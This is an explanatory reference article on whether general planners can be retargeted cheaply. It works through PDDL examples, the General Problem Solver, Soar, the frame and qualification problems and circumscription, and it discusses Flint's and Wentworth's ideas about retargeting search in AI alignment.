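# Is it cheap to retarget a general planner if its world model must be rewritten for each task?

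## What is a general planner, and what does it mean to retarget one?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, the actions available in it and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Researchers have built planners since the General Problem Solver of the 1950s. A planner is general if the same program can plan parcel deliveries, solve puzzles and schedule factory work, with only the description changing between tasks.

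In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving, in a formal language, that some strategy leads to its goal. They also held that no program can act intelligently in the world without a general representation of that world. Giving such a program a new goal looks easy, because a goal can be a single line. It is much less obvious that its representation of the world can stay the same.

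Retargeting also matters outside planning. People who write about optimizers (systems that push the world towards some outcome) often start by picturing a fixed search program that will pursue a different outcome if its goal is replaced. Planners are the programs that come closest to this picture, so they are a good place to check it.

### A robot, a parcel and three rooms

In a simple planning problem, three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row. A robot is in A, a parcel is in C, and someone wants the parcel in A. The robot has three actions: it can move to an adjoining room, pick up the parcel, and drop it.

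A *fluent* is a fact that actions can make true or false. The example needs four kinds. `robot-at` gives the robot's room, `at` gives the room where the parcel lies, `holding` is true while the robot has the parcel in its gripper, and `hand-empty` is true while the gripper is empty. The relation `connected` records which rooms adjoin, and it is not a fluent because no action changes it. A *state* is a full account of which facts hold at one moment. The robot can be in any of three rooms, and the parcel can be in any of those rooms or in the gripper, which makes twelve possible states.

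An *action* has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Here is the whole of `move`:

```
(:action move
   :parameters   (?from ?to)
   :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
   :effect       (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are variables, so this one definition covers every step between adjoining rooms. The robot can move from its current room to an adjoining one, after which it is in the new room and no longer in the old one. `pick` needs the robot and the parcel in the same room and an empty hand. Afterwards the robot holds the parcel, the hand is not empty and the parcel is no longer in the room. `drop` does the reverse. While the robot carries the parcel, the parcel has no location, so the definition of `move` doesn't need to mention parcels.

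The *initial state* is the state at the start, and the *goal* is a condition that the final state must satisfy, here `(at parcel A)`. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. The shortest plan has six steps: move to B, move to C, pick up the parcel, move to B, move to A, and drop the parcel.

The *engine* is the search program that finds the plan. With only twelve states, any engine works, even one that tries everything. Larger problems need *guidance*, which means heuristics, orderings or advice about where to search first, such as a preference for states where the parcel is nearer its destination. The fluents, the fixed relation and the actions make up the *domain model*, which describes what can be true in this kind of task and what each action requires and changes.

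### What goes in which file

The notation above is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues defined it in *PDDL* (1998) for that year's planning competition, so that people could run different planners on the same problems and compare the results.

PDDL splits a task into a domain and a problem. The domain definition holds the domain model: the types of object, the fluents and fixed relations (PDDL lumps these together as "predicates") and the actions. The problem definition gives the name of its domain, the objects, the initial state and the goal. Ghallab and colleagues also defined a stricter version of the language, for the convenience of people implementing planners, which allows only one definition per file. Domain and problem then sit in separate files. For the parcel robot the problem file is short:

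```
(define (problem fetch)
   (:domain parcels)
   (:objects A B C parcel)
   (:init (robot-at A) (at parcel C) (hand-empty)
          (connected A B) (connected B A)
          (connected B C) (connected C B))
   (:goal (at parcel A)))
```

The problem file doesn't define moving or picking up. The same domain file would also work for a building with forty rooms. A second problem in the same building doesn't need to repeat the starting facts, because the language lets a problem's author name an initial situation and reuse it.

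Neither file is meant to include advice about which actions to use for which goals. Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and none of this "advice". They still expected almost every planner to need advice, and each to need a different extension of the notation to express it.

Even this small model raises two old difficulties with describing actions. One is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy restates in his draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987): how to describe what an action changes without also listing every fluent it leaves alone. In plain logic, the parcel robot's model would need five extra statements, such as one saying that picking up the parcel doesn't move the robot. PDDL avoids them by assuming that anything not mentioned in an action's effects stays the same.

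The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), used the example of a rowboat, which will get someone across a river provided that it has oars and rowlocks, that these are unbroken, and that they fit each other. More conditions can always be added. The precondition of `move` is incomplete in the same way, since it leaves out flat batteries and a cupboard in the doorway.

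The choice of fluents also determines which planners can use the model. Ghallab and colleagues illustrate PDDL with a briefcase that travels between home and office. In their version, an object keeps a location while it is inside the briefcase, so moving the briefcase must update the location of everything in it. This takes an effect of the form "for every object, if it is inside, then it moves too". A planner that accepts only the plainer notation of STRIPS, an influential planner from 1971, can't handle such an effect. The plainer notation is enough for the parcel robot because whoever wrote its model chose to give a carried parcel no location.

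### Three new tasks

Suppose the parcel should go to B instead of A. The goal line changes by one symbol, from `(at parcel A)` to `(at parcel B)`. The domain file, the objects and the initial state stay the same. The engine now returns a five-step plan, without the last move. This is a *goal change*, which means that the goal is new but the domain model is the same.

Even in a model this small, the goal can change in many ways. A goal specifies a set of acceptable states. If the notation allows "and", "or" and "not", the facts of the parcel model can describe any of the 4,095 non-empty sets of its twelve states. The robot can get from any state to any other, so all of these goals have plans, but they concern only where the robot and the parcel are.

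If the doors between the rooms now have locks, the goal is still `(at parcel A)`, but the domain model is out of date. An engine using that model returns the old six-step plan, which leaves the robot at a locked door. Fixing the model means adding one fluent (`locked`), one action (`unlock`), and one precondition to `move` that the door is not locked. This is a *domain change*, a new task that requires extending or replacing the domain model.

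Even this small repair involves some decisions. The model records "A is connected to B" and "B is connected to A" as separate facts, so if `locked` follows the same pattern, `unlock` should clear both directions. Otherwise, the robot can enter a room and find the way back locked. The choice between `locked` and `unlocked` as the fluent also matters, because PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the fluent is `locked`, every older problem file still describes a building with open doors, and the old plans still work. If it is `unlocked`, those files now describe a building with every door locked, and the plan for fetching the parcel grows from six steps to eight.

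The last task is to make the door between A and B red. This goal can't be written in the current model, which has no fluent for colour, no name for red, and no doors, only pairs of rooms that connect. To state the goal, someone must add doors as objects, a relation between each door and the rooms it joins, and a fluent for colour. With only those additions, the goal is well formed, but the engine can search every reachable state without finding a red door because no action changes the colour of anything. So the model also needs a painting action. A more careful model would include a can of paint, and its author would then have to decide whether the robot can hold the can and the parcel at once.

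One could try to borrow `spray-paint`, an action in Ghallab and colleagues' manual that involves a robot and a colour. It colours every physical object at the robot's location, so spraying the door red would turn a parcel beside it red too. It also fails to make the old colour false. Since PDDL leaves unmentioned facts unchanged, a blue door would become both blue and red, and the engine would treat the goal as achieved. The action is only there to illustrate a point of syntax, but it shows how a short, sensible-looking description can be wrong.

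### The claim that retargeting is cheap

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) includes the idea of retargeting in its account of optimization. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley and a team of people building a house are both examples.

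Such systems can still differ in their *retargetability*. Flint's test is whether a system can be given a different target "using only a microscopic perturbation" and remain an optimizing system. His example is a robot that moves a vase. Changing a few of its memory registers makes it take the vase somewhere else. Generally, no change that small will make the ball roll to a different spot. A tree is somewhere in between, since it would grow leaves of another shape only if the genetic code were edited in all of its cells at once.

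The parcel robot passes this test easily, since changing two bits of a text file is enough to retarget it. The vase robot's registers contain a location, so every value written into them is another place for the vase, and none represents a clean vase. Flint's test is fairly weak because it requires only that a tiny change can reach *some* other target. A robot can pass it even if most of the targets anyone might care about are out of reach.

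Flint's simplest optimizing system, a program of a few lines that computes the square root of two, has the same limitation. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly steps downhill on the function (x² − 2)², using the slope 4x(x² − 2). Replacing the 2 inside the brackets with a 3 makes the program find the square root of three. For the cube root of two, someone has to change the function to (x³ − 2)² and work out the new slope, 6x²(x³ − 2). That edit could still be called small, but it needs a person who knows some calculus.

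John Wentworth makes bolder use of the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It relies on *general-purpose search*, a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. Wentworth argues that if training a powerful AI system happens to produce such a process inside it, researchers with very good tools for interpreting the system's internals could find the process, find the system's own concept of what they want it to pursue, and make that concept the goal of the search. He calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

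For this to work, Wentworth explicitly assumes that the search process exists and that the system already has an internal concept for the target, such as human values or what the user intends. In planning terms, the second assumption means that the domain model already contains the fluents needed to write the new goal, which excludes the red door case by assumption. Wentworth allows that some targets may be hard to express in a system's internal language, and he expects that learning which ones will take a lot of experimentation.

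In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a reader asked Wentworth whether an adult human could be retargeted in this way. Wentworth gave a qualified yes and cited one man's job as an example. Over a couple of years, the man had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, among much else. Wentworth concludes that there is clearly a retargetable search process in the man.

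The list is good evidence that people can take on very different goals, but weaker evidence that they can do so without changing their world models. Someone who has never shipped books abroad has to find out about customs forms and last posting dates along the way, which means adding to their model. General-purpose search, as Wentworth uses the term, turns a goal into a plan but doesn't include acquiring that knowledge.

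The claim to test is that a general planner can take on a new task when someone changes only its goal.

### What a new task costs

Testing the claim requires a list of the other things that might have to change. The following bookkeeping is this reference's own and comes from none of the authors above. Hold the engine fixed. Then:

**cost of a new task = edit to the domain model + edit to the guidance + edit to the goal + description of the initial state, unless sensors supply it**

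Retargeting is cheap, in the sense of the claim, if the edit to the goal is the only term that isn't zero. For the parcel robot the entries come out like this:

| New task | Domain model | Guidance | Goal | Initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel to B | nothing | nothing, unless the guidance is specific to A | one symbol | nothing |
| Doors may be locked | one fluent, one action, one precondition | possibly, if it ignores the time spent on locks | nothing | which doors are locked |
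| Door must be red | doors as a kind of object, one relation, one fluent, one action | possibly, since the old guidance concerns parcels | a new condition | the doors, the rooms they join, their colours |

The initial state is exempt because a robot with a camera can often fill it in without help. But sensors can supply values only for facts that the model can represent. If the model doesn't include colour, it can't record that a door is red, even when the camera is pointed at it. In PDDL, the initial state and the goal are also in the same file, so a new problem file can change much more than the goal.

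The entries for guidance are hard to classify. If the parcel robot came with the advice "when holding the parcel, head for A", that advice would shorten the search for the original task but misdirect it if the goal changed to B. Ghallab and colleagues described advice as a matter of which actions to use for which goals, so it is unsurprising if advice stops being useful when the goal changes. Rohin Shah raised a similar objection to Wentworth, who replied that programs can generate heuristics automatically.

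The size of an edit can mean the length of text changed, the human labour involved or the computing time used, and an edit that is small on one measure can be large on another.

Adding nineteen more parcels to the original task, all bound for A, takes a few minutes of typing. Each parcel needs a name, a starting location and a line of goal, and the domain model doesn't change. But the number of possible states goes from twelve to about 80 billion, if the robot can still hold only one parcel at a time. An engine with good guidance may need to visit very few of these states, but one that tries everything, which was adequate for a single parcel, is now more or less useless.

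Adding locks takes a lot of labour for a small change in the text. The new precondition in `move` is only a few words long, but somebody has to discover that it is missing, quite possibly by watching a plan fail, and then choose between `locked` and `unlocked` with every existing problem file in mind. A robot that learned about locks from experience would need no new text and perhaps little labour, but it would use computing time and run into some doors while learning.

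Flint's word "microscopic" describes the physical size of a change, which is closest to length of text. Someone who wants to put an existing planner to a new use will usually care more about labour. In Wentworth's proposal, too, the rewiring might be tiny but still take a lot of labour, because somebody must first find the search process and the right concept inside the trained system. He assumes that the tools for doing so exist.

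## What did the General Problem Solver need for each new task?

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, had produced its first proof the year before, but it could only prove theorems in propositional logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's research, the three wanted a single program that would model how people solve problems in many domains, rather than having to build a new program for each task.

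### Means-ends analysis

GPS uses *means-ends analysis*, which looks for a difference between the present situation and the goal, then for an action that reduces it. In one early puzzle given to GPS, for example, three missionaries and three cannibals stand on the left bank of a river with a boat that holds two people. Everyone can row. All six must get to the right bank, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries.

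1. Compare the situation with the goal. Six people are on the left bank and there should be none.
2. Find an operator (GPS's word for an action) that reduces this difference. Rowing two people from left to right does, and nothing prevents it, so a missionary and a cannibal cross.
3. Compare again. Four people are still on the left. The same operator is relevant, but it doesn't apply, because the boat is on the right.
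4. Make the obstacle a subgoal: get the boat back to the left. Rowing from right to left achieves this. The cannibal can't go, since three cannibals would then outnumber two missionaries, so the missionary does.
5. Return to the operator that was waiting for the boat.

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes three types of goal behind these steps: transform one object into another, reduce a difference, and apply an operator. Pursuing one type of goal can create goals of another type, so the program builds a tree of goals and subgoals.

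The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. The sixth is awkward because half of the people who have got across must return. Two missionaries and two cannibals are on the right by then, and the only legal move that doesn't undo the previous crossing is to send back one missionary and one cannibal. A program that never sent back more than one rower at a time would be stuck here. Knowing that there are too many people on the left doesn't help much with finding this move.

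### What a task specification contained

Nothing in the general method mentions boats or cannibals. In GPS-2-2, the version that Newell documents, the core of the program deals only with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. Everything specific to a kind of task is in a separate part called a task environment. Newell's guide doesn't sort the contents into goal, domain model and guidance, but for the missionaries puzzle they divide roughly like this:

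| Item | What it covers in the puzzle | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Starting object | everyone on the left bank | initial state |
| Desired object | everyone on the right bank | goal |
| Operators | the possible boat trips | domain model |
| Admissibility test | whether cannibals outnumber missionaries | domain model |
| Differences | ways in which a position falls short, such as people on the wrong bank | guidance |
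| Table of connections | which operators are relevant to which difference | guidance |
| Ordering of differences | which differences are harder or more important | guidance |
| Matching details | how to compare two positions, and when they count as the same | partly domain model, partly guidance |

A task environment also needed routines to convert the input into GPS's internal format and to print the results.

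Much of this list is guidance, which GPS needed. A planner that tries everything can solve a small problem with only the domain model and the goal. But GPS chose an operator by looking up the current difference in the table of connections, so without a table for the task it had practically nothing to try.

Newell puts the core at about 4,700 words of computer memory, the task environment for logic at 2,100 and the one for missionaries and cannibals at 900. These were the only two complete environments in GPS-2-2. The figures are approximate because the program was under constant revision. Still, a new kind of task clearly required adding much more to the program than a new goal did.

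Much of what GPS needed for a new task was program code. In logic, most operators are *forms*, patterns such as "A or B can be rewritten as B or A", and the core had code for applying any form. Boat trips are awkward to express as forms, so the missionaries environment included its own routine for carrying them out. Routines took up about 600 of the environment's 900 words. The environment contained only one problem, so nobody was using the ability to replace the goal there.

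The core also changed partly. People who solved the puzzle with physical pieces often knew only the starting position, the current one and the one they had just left, whereas people working on logic could see their earlier results on a blackboard. To simulate the puzzle solvers, Newell and his colleagues gave GPS an alternative top-level routine. Newell says the routine was written fairly generally but never tried on any other task.

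Changing the goal within logic took little work. Each run had a specification sheet that named the task environment in one entry and the top goal in another. In the guide's example, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". To pose a different problem, a user wrote down the new expressions and changed the top-goal entry. The operators, differences and table of connections stayed the same.

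### Trigonometry on paper

Newell also works through what it would take to add a new kind of task, using trigonometric identities as the example. He warns that this "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". He goes through the eighteen entries in the logic environment and asks whether trigonometry needs each one.

His draft for trigonometry has eleven entries. Six reuse existing material, including logic's routine for comparing two expressions, which he thinks will do as a start. The five new entries are the list of operators, the table of connections, the ordering of differences, and the routines for reading and printing expressions. He leaves out the other seven, at least at first.

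The short list leaves out some of the work. Most trigonometric rules can be written as forms, but simplifying an expression means repeatedly applying many small rules, such as that x divided by x is 1. Newell recommends a special program for this. An earlier version, written for the first GPS, had about 200 instructions. Someone also has to decide how to represent numbers and when to do arithmetic.

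GPS can use the rule that A(B + C) equals AB + AC because the rule has a fixed number of terms, but it has no way to state the same rule for a sum of any length. Newell calls this a much more difficult problem and avoids it by allowing only fixed numbers of terms.

Even the minus sign requires a decision. If it is an operation on two terms, as in x − y, logic's rules for double negation are of no use and the simplifying program has to take over their job. If it applies to one term, so that x − y becomes x + (−y), those rules may be reusable, but the input routine has to change. Newell concludes that "basic decisions about representation can affect everything else". (Saul Amarel later made a related point with the missionaries puzzle itself, by reformulating it so that it needs far less search.)

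GPS needed all this for a task that Newell chose because its similarity to logic made it almost certain to be easy. He expected representation to be a much more intricate problem for chess or various puzzles.

### Ernst and Newell widen the range

In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) held GPS's problem-solving methods fixed and tried to increase the number of kinds of task to which it could apply them. They started from GPS-2-5, a later version than the one in Newell's guide. It and its predecessors had solved only three kinds of problem. Ernst and Newell attributed this mainly to representation. Most tasks couldn't be stated in a form that the program accepted, so its methods couldn't be tried on them.

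In one extension of GPS, Ernst and Newell allowed a goal to be a set of constraints, which any number of objects might satisfy. GPS had been designed to transform one object into another, which works when the desired object is known, as in proving that one logical expression follows from another. A person integrating a function can't specify the answer in advance, but can specify that it must contain no integral sign. The parcel robot's goal, `(at parcel A)`, is similar, since it specifies where the parcel must be but leaves the robot free to be in any of the three rooms.

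Handling a set of constraints required new code in the engine, because GPS found differences by matching two objects part by part, and a set of constraints can't be matched that way. The new code had to check the current object against each constraint and, if one failed, produce a difference that the table of connections could use. Without that difference, GPS could recognize a solution but would have no way to guide its search for one.

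In the other extension, Ernst and Newell represented an operator as a set of tests and a set of transformations. For rowing a missionary and a cannibal to the right, the tests would be that the boat, at least one missionary and at least one cannibal are on the left, and that the trip leaves no missionaries outnumbered. The transformations would move the two people and the boat. This representation is close to the preconditions and effects of a modern planning action, and it lets an author describe a boat trip as data instead of writing a routine for it.

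When an operator was written as a form, GPS could match the current object against the form's input pattern to find out why the operator didn't apply. A list of tests has no such pattern, so GPS again needed new code to run the tests, carry out the transformations and convert a failed test into a difference. It could then still set a subgoal, such as fetching the boat.

Ernst and Newell kept GPS's methods, such as reducing differences and setting subgoals, but rewrote some of the processes those methods depend on, so it is a little misleading to say that they kept the engine fixed. They even had to rebuild the part that holds the goal, although a goal is supposed to be replaceable without changing anything else. Once GPS could handle constraints, though, a new goal made of familiar constraints didn't require more code.

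With these changes, GPS handled eleven kinds of task, among them symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi. The book that followed, *GPS* (1969), is usually credited with the same number. Each task needed its own specification, not just a new goal. Someone had to supply the objects and operators, choose and rank the differences, connect them to operators, and settle the details of matching. The count shows that eleven quite different tasks could fit one format, but it doesn't measure how much thought it took to make them fit.

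The new version of GPS handled a wider range of tasks but failed on many logic problems that GPS-2-5 had solved, because it used simpler differences. Differences narrow down the choice of operator. In the extreme case, if the only difference is "these two things are not the same", every operator is equally relevant and means-ends analysis provides no guidance. GPS had previously used comparison routines written specially for logic, and Ernst and Newell made it more general partly by giving up such help.

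### McCarthy's verdict

In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1986 as a belated version of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, McCarthy credits GPS with being the first system to separate the problem-solving structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. But he considers it unsuccessful as a general problem solver. He argues that problems in general don't consist of transforming one expression into another by a set of rules, and that most of the knowledge needed to solve them can't easily be expressed as such rules.

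The first of these complaints seems less damaging after Ernst and Newell's changes, because a goal no longer had to be an expression and an operator could be more than a rewriting rule. The complaint about knowledge is harder to answer. In arguing for stating facts in logic, McCarthy gave the example that two objects make a noise when they collide. Someone can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or conclude from silence that two cars didn't hit each other. A GPS operator for colliding objects would cover making a noise but not the conclusion about the cars, because drawing that conclusion isn't a step towards any goal of changing the situation.

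McCarthy thought the key to generality was a language for expressing common-sense knowledge in a database that any program could consult. A new task would then take much less work, because most of its domain model would already exist. He didn't claim to have such a database, and his own attempts to write the facts in logic ran into the frame and qualification problems. In 1986 he considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

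### Newell and Simon's side

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) lists five things GPS needs before it can start: a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing states, operators with their conditions, differences with tests for detecting them, and a table of connections. Only the first specifies the goal. He adds that the problems the world presents are generally ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a problem solver.

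Critics had concluded that the real problem solving takes place during this preparation. Simon repeats a reply that he and Newell had made elsewhere. If the critics were right, only the first of several tasks from the same environment would be a problem for a person, who could reuse its formulation for the rest. But later tasks are plainly problems too, since someone who has learned the rules of logic can still find the next theorem hard.

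The reply is correct, and it is a good argument that search contributes to solving problems. But it applies only to tasks from the same environment, which are mostly goal changes in the terms used here, because the domain model already exists. It is little help in judging how much work it takes to move from logic to trigonometry. The critics' description fits the missionaries environment rather well, since that environment has only one problem. Simon himself grants that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them.

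Simon didn't think ill-structured problems were out of AI's reach. An architect designing a house can't list all the possible materials and structures in advance, and new alternatives emerge during the work. Simon saw no reason to think that handling such cases would require new kinds of problem-solving process. If he was right, the domain model could grow without a new kind of engine. But the additions would still have to come from a source such as the architect's memory or reference library.

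In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) warns readers that he is a partisan and defends search against a different challenge. From the mid-1960s, some researchers came to believe that intelligence depended mainly on large amounts of specific knowledge. Newell accepts that the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reproduced specialist skills such as medical diagnosis, got their power from such knowledge. He points out, though, that they still used heuristic search, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge supplied. This is a reason to keep a general engine, but it isn't evidence that the engine can take on a new field with little work.

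### What Soar kept

Newell's later work with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom gives a better idea of how far the approach could go. *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) describes a system descended from GPS that treats every task as a search through a *problem space*, a set of states and the operators that lead from one state to another. The goal is a desired state or, when many states will do, a test for them, as with checkmate in chess. Soar also extended GPS's use of subgoals. If Soar's knowledge isn't enough to choose an operator, making that choice becomes a subgoal with its own search.

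Laird and colleagues ran more than a dozen search methods on Soar, including means-ends analysis. A user doesn't have to choose a method for each task, because the method follows from what Soar's rules contain about the task. Soar also learns by *chunking*, which turns the result of work on a subgoal into a new rule. It can acquire heuristics this way and sometimes apply them to related tasks. Soar's users therefore have to supply less guidance for a new task than GPS's users, who had to supply it in great detail.

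Soar had to be given a domain model for each new task. In the eight puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a small board, it needed rules that set up the board, proposed the possible moves and carried them out. Laird and colleagues call this knowledge task implementation. Further rules, which they call search control, helped Soar choose between moves. They list acquiring new tasks automatically and creating new representations among the major capabilities that Soar still lacked.

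By 1987 Laird and colleagues had run Soar on about twenty kinds of small puzzles and routine tasks, as well as parts of several larger systems. The largest was a version of R1, an expert system with 3,300 rules that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. They gave Soar the knowledge that R1 already contained rather than having it work out how to configure a computer. They reproduced about a quarter of R1's functionality and left the rest until someone thought it worth the effort.

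## Why does describing actions to a planner take so much work?

Users of both GPS and Soar had to write down what the actions in each new task do. This takes much more work in logic, which McCarthy favoured for such descriptions, than in English. Rowing across a river changes only a few things, so a sentence of English covers it. But people who describe an action leave nearly everything unstated, and a proof can't use a fact that nobody has stated.

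### Moving and painting

McCarthy's notation for actions is the *situation calculus*. A situation is the state of the world at one moment, and `result(e, s)` stands for the situation that follows if event e happens in situation s. In his 1986 text on generality, McCarthy uses the notation to describe moving and painting blocks:

```
clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x)
      → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l
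color(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c
```

If block x has nothing on top of it, location l is free and x isn't too heavy, then moving x to l puts it at l. Painting x with colour c gives it that colour.

Suppose someone paints a block red and then moves it to the table. These two axioms don't imply that the block is still red afterwards, because neither of them connects moving with colour. McCarthy therefore adds four *frame axioms*, statements about what an action leaves alone:

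```
color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)
y ≠ x → loc(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = loc(y, s)
loc(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = loc(x, s)
y ≠ x → color(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = color(x, s)
```

Moving a block doesn't change any colours or move other blocks, and painting a block doesn't move anything or change the colour of other blocks. With axioms for these facts, a program can prove that the block is red at the end. It still can't prove that the block is on the table, because `move` requires the top of the block to be clear, and no axiom here rules out that painting a block puts something on top of it. McCarthy was only giving a sample, so this isn't a mistake, but it shows how easy such omissions are to miss.

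The number of frame axioms grows quickly. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, a lecture that includes some of the logician Ray Reiter's slides, puts the worst case for A actions and F fluents at about 2 × A × F. The 2 is there because a true-or-false fluent needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. (Colour and location have values instead, which is why McCarthy needed only four axioms for two actions and two fluents.)

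The parcel robot has three actions and four fluents, so it needs at most 24 frame axioms, two for each pair of action and fluent. Locks add one action and one fluent, which raises the maximum to 40. The true figure is lower, because pairs where the action affects the fluent can be left out. If one statement can also cover both staying true and staying false, the robot needs the five statements mentioned earlier, or twelve with locks. Either way, the total depends on the number of actions multiplied by the number of fluents. In a model with 50 of each, one new fluent could require 100 more frame axioms, nearly all of them as dull as the statement that unlocking a door doesn't move the parcel. One of Soutchanski's examples is that an object keeps its colour when a country elects a new prime minister.

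This makes a model hard to extend, because every small addition affects everything already in it. As McCarthy points out, if new actions and features can always turn up, "the axiomatization of an action is never completed".

### Two ways to stop listing

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson's planner STRIPS (1971) avoided frame axioms by treating a state as a database of sentences. Each action has one list of sentences to delete and another to add. Sentences on neither list stay in the database, so the program gets the next state by editing the current one, without having to prove what stayed the same. The design was also meant to make planning faster. According to McCarthy, the theorem provers of 1969 couldn't control their search and were too slow for planning, so STRIPS used logic only for reasoning within a single situation.

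McCarthy also notes that people had to choose the sentences in the database very carefully. Suppose the parcel robot's database starts with the true sentence "the robot and the parcel are in different rooms". When the robot walks to room C, where the parcel is, `move` deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. It doesn't delete the sentence about different rooms, so the database now contains a contradiction.

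Vladimir Lifschitz worked out in 1987 when the STRIPS rule is safe. Actions can change simple facts such as `(at parcel C)`, as long as their lists record the changes correctly. Any more complicated sentence has to be true in every state. Basic PDDL satisfies the second condition by building states only from simple facts. An author can still forget to delete a fact, which is how the door in the first section became both blue and red.

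Reiter's remedy stays within logic. In *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (Reiter, 1991), it takes the form of one *successor-state axiom* for each fluent, which gives all the ways in which that fluent can be true after an action. For `holding`, the derivation goes like this:

1. Write down the effects. `pick` makes `holding` true and `drop` makes it false.
2. Assume that the list is complete. If the robot wasn't holding the parcel and now is, the action was `pick`. If it was holding the parcel and now isn't, the action was `drop`.
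3. Combine these into one statement, where `do(a, s)` is Reiter's notation for the result of action a:

```
holding(do(a, s)) ↔ a = pick ∨ (holding(s) ∧ a ≠ drop)
```

The robot holds the parcel after an action if and only if the action was picking it up, or the robot already held it and the action wasn't dropping it. This rule applies to every action, including `move`, `unlock` and any added later, and it implies all the frame axioms for `holding`.

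A model then needs one such axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action. The parcel robot needs seven axioms instead of 24, or nine instead of 40 once there are locks. Soutchanski doesn't count the axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions. There are on the order of A² of these, but they are boilerplate.

The axiom for `locked` is short:

```
locked(x, y, do(a, s)) ↔ locked(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ unlock(x, y) ∧ a ≠ unlock(y, x)
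```

The axioms for the old fluents don't change, because unlocking a door affects none of them. But an action that kicks the parcel into the next room would change `at`, so someone would have to revise the axiom for `at`, or keep the effects in a separate list and have a program rebuild the axiom from them. In PDDL, the author would only need to add the `kick` action.

The full title of Reiter's paper calls this a simple solution "(sometimes)" because, as Soutchanski explains, the method is for actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and are described without reference to time. The method also assumes that the person describing the actions has spelled out every indirect effect. However, *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) explains that general constraints on states can imply both indirect effects and extra preconditions.

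Within those limits, the frame problem adds almost no work per task. Fikes and Nilsson, and later Reiter, dealt with it once, in the design of the language. Someone who adds locks to the parcel robot's PDDL file writes no statements about what unlocking leaves unchanged. So if changing a planner's task takes a lot of work, the frame problem in its original, technical sense isn't the reason.

### Flat batteries and wet floors

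The qualification problem looks similar to the frame problem, and PDDL handles it with much the same rule. It assumes that anything an action's preconditions don't mention can't stop the action. This kind of rule works much less well for preconditions than for effects.

Someone who can list everything that unlocking a door changes can infer that everything else stays the same. But they can't use a similar shortcut to find everything that might stop a robot from moving to the next room. The door could be locked, the battery flat or the floor wet, and someone has to learn each of these facts separately. Reiter's method doesn't help here. As Soutchanski presents it, the approach is to ignore the "minor" qualifications and assume that the stated preconditions are complete.

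McCarthy's proposal was *circumscription*, which lets an author state a rule with an open-ended exception. The device is a predicate, `ab`, for "abnormal". Applied to the parcel robot, it looks like this:

```
robot-at(f, s) ∧ connected(f, t) ∧ ¬ab(f, t, s)
      → robot-at(t, result(move(f, t), s))
```

The robot gets from f to t if nothing is abnormal about the trip. This rule is useless by itself, because a program would have to prove that nothing is abnormal before applying it. Circumscription rules out needless abnormalities by discarding any interpretation of the facts if another one fits the same facts with only some of its abnormalities. If the facts don't mention any trouble, the program can then conclude that there is none and that the robot arrives.

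Exceptions are now one-line additions:

```
locked(f, t, s)  → ab(f, t, s)
battery-flat(s)  → ab(f, t, s)
wet(f, s)        → ab(f, t, s)
```

If the program is told that the battery is flat, it stops concluding that the robot will arrive, and nobody has to change the rule about moving. Logicians call this reasoning *nonmonotonic* because a new fact can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. McCarthy also labels each abnormality with an "aspect", so a block that is abnormally hard to move can still be normal to paint.

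For a planner, though, withdrawing a conclusion is only part of the fix. To handle a flat battery, the model also needs a charger, the charger's location and a charging action, and `move` needs a new effect because moving now uses power. On a wet floor, the robot may usually get across and only occasionally slide into a wall, but an ordinary PDDL precondition is either satisfied or not. Whoever writes the model has to either forbid wet floors, which rules out plans that would probably have worked, or ignore them.

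### The gun that unloaded itself

McCarthy also wanted to use circumscription to solve the frame problem. In his 1986 axioms, an object stays where it is unless something is abnormal, and moving it counts as an abnormality. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, found that this use of circumscription fails on a tiny example, which became known as the *Yale shooting problem*.

Fred is alive when someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires at him. Loading makes the gun loaded, firing a loaded gun kills Fred, and waiting has no listed effects. By default, every fluent keeps its value, and every change counts as an abnormality. Fred should be dead at the end.

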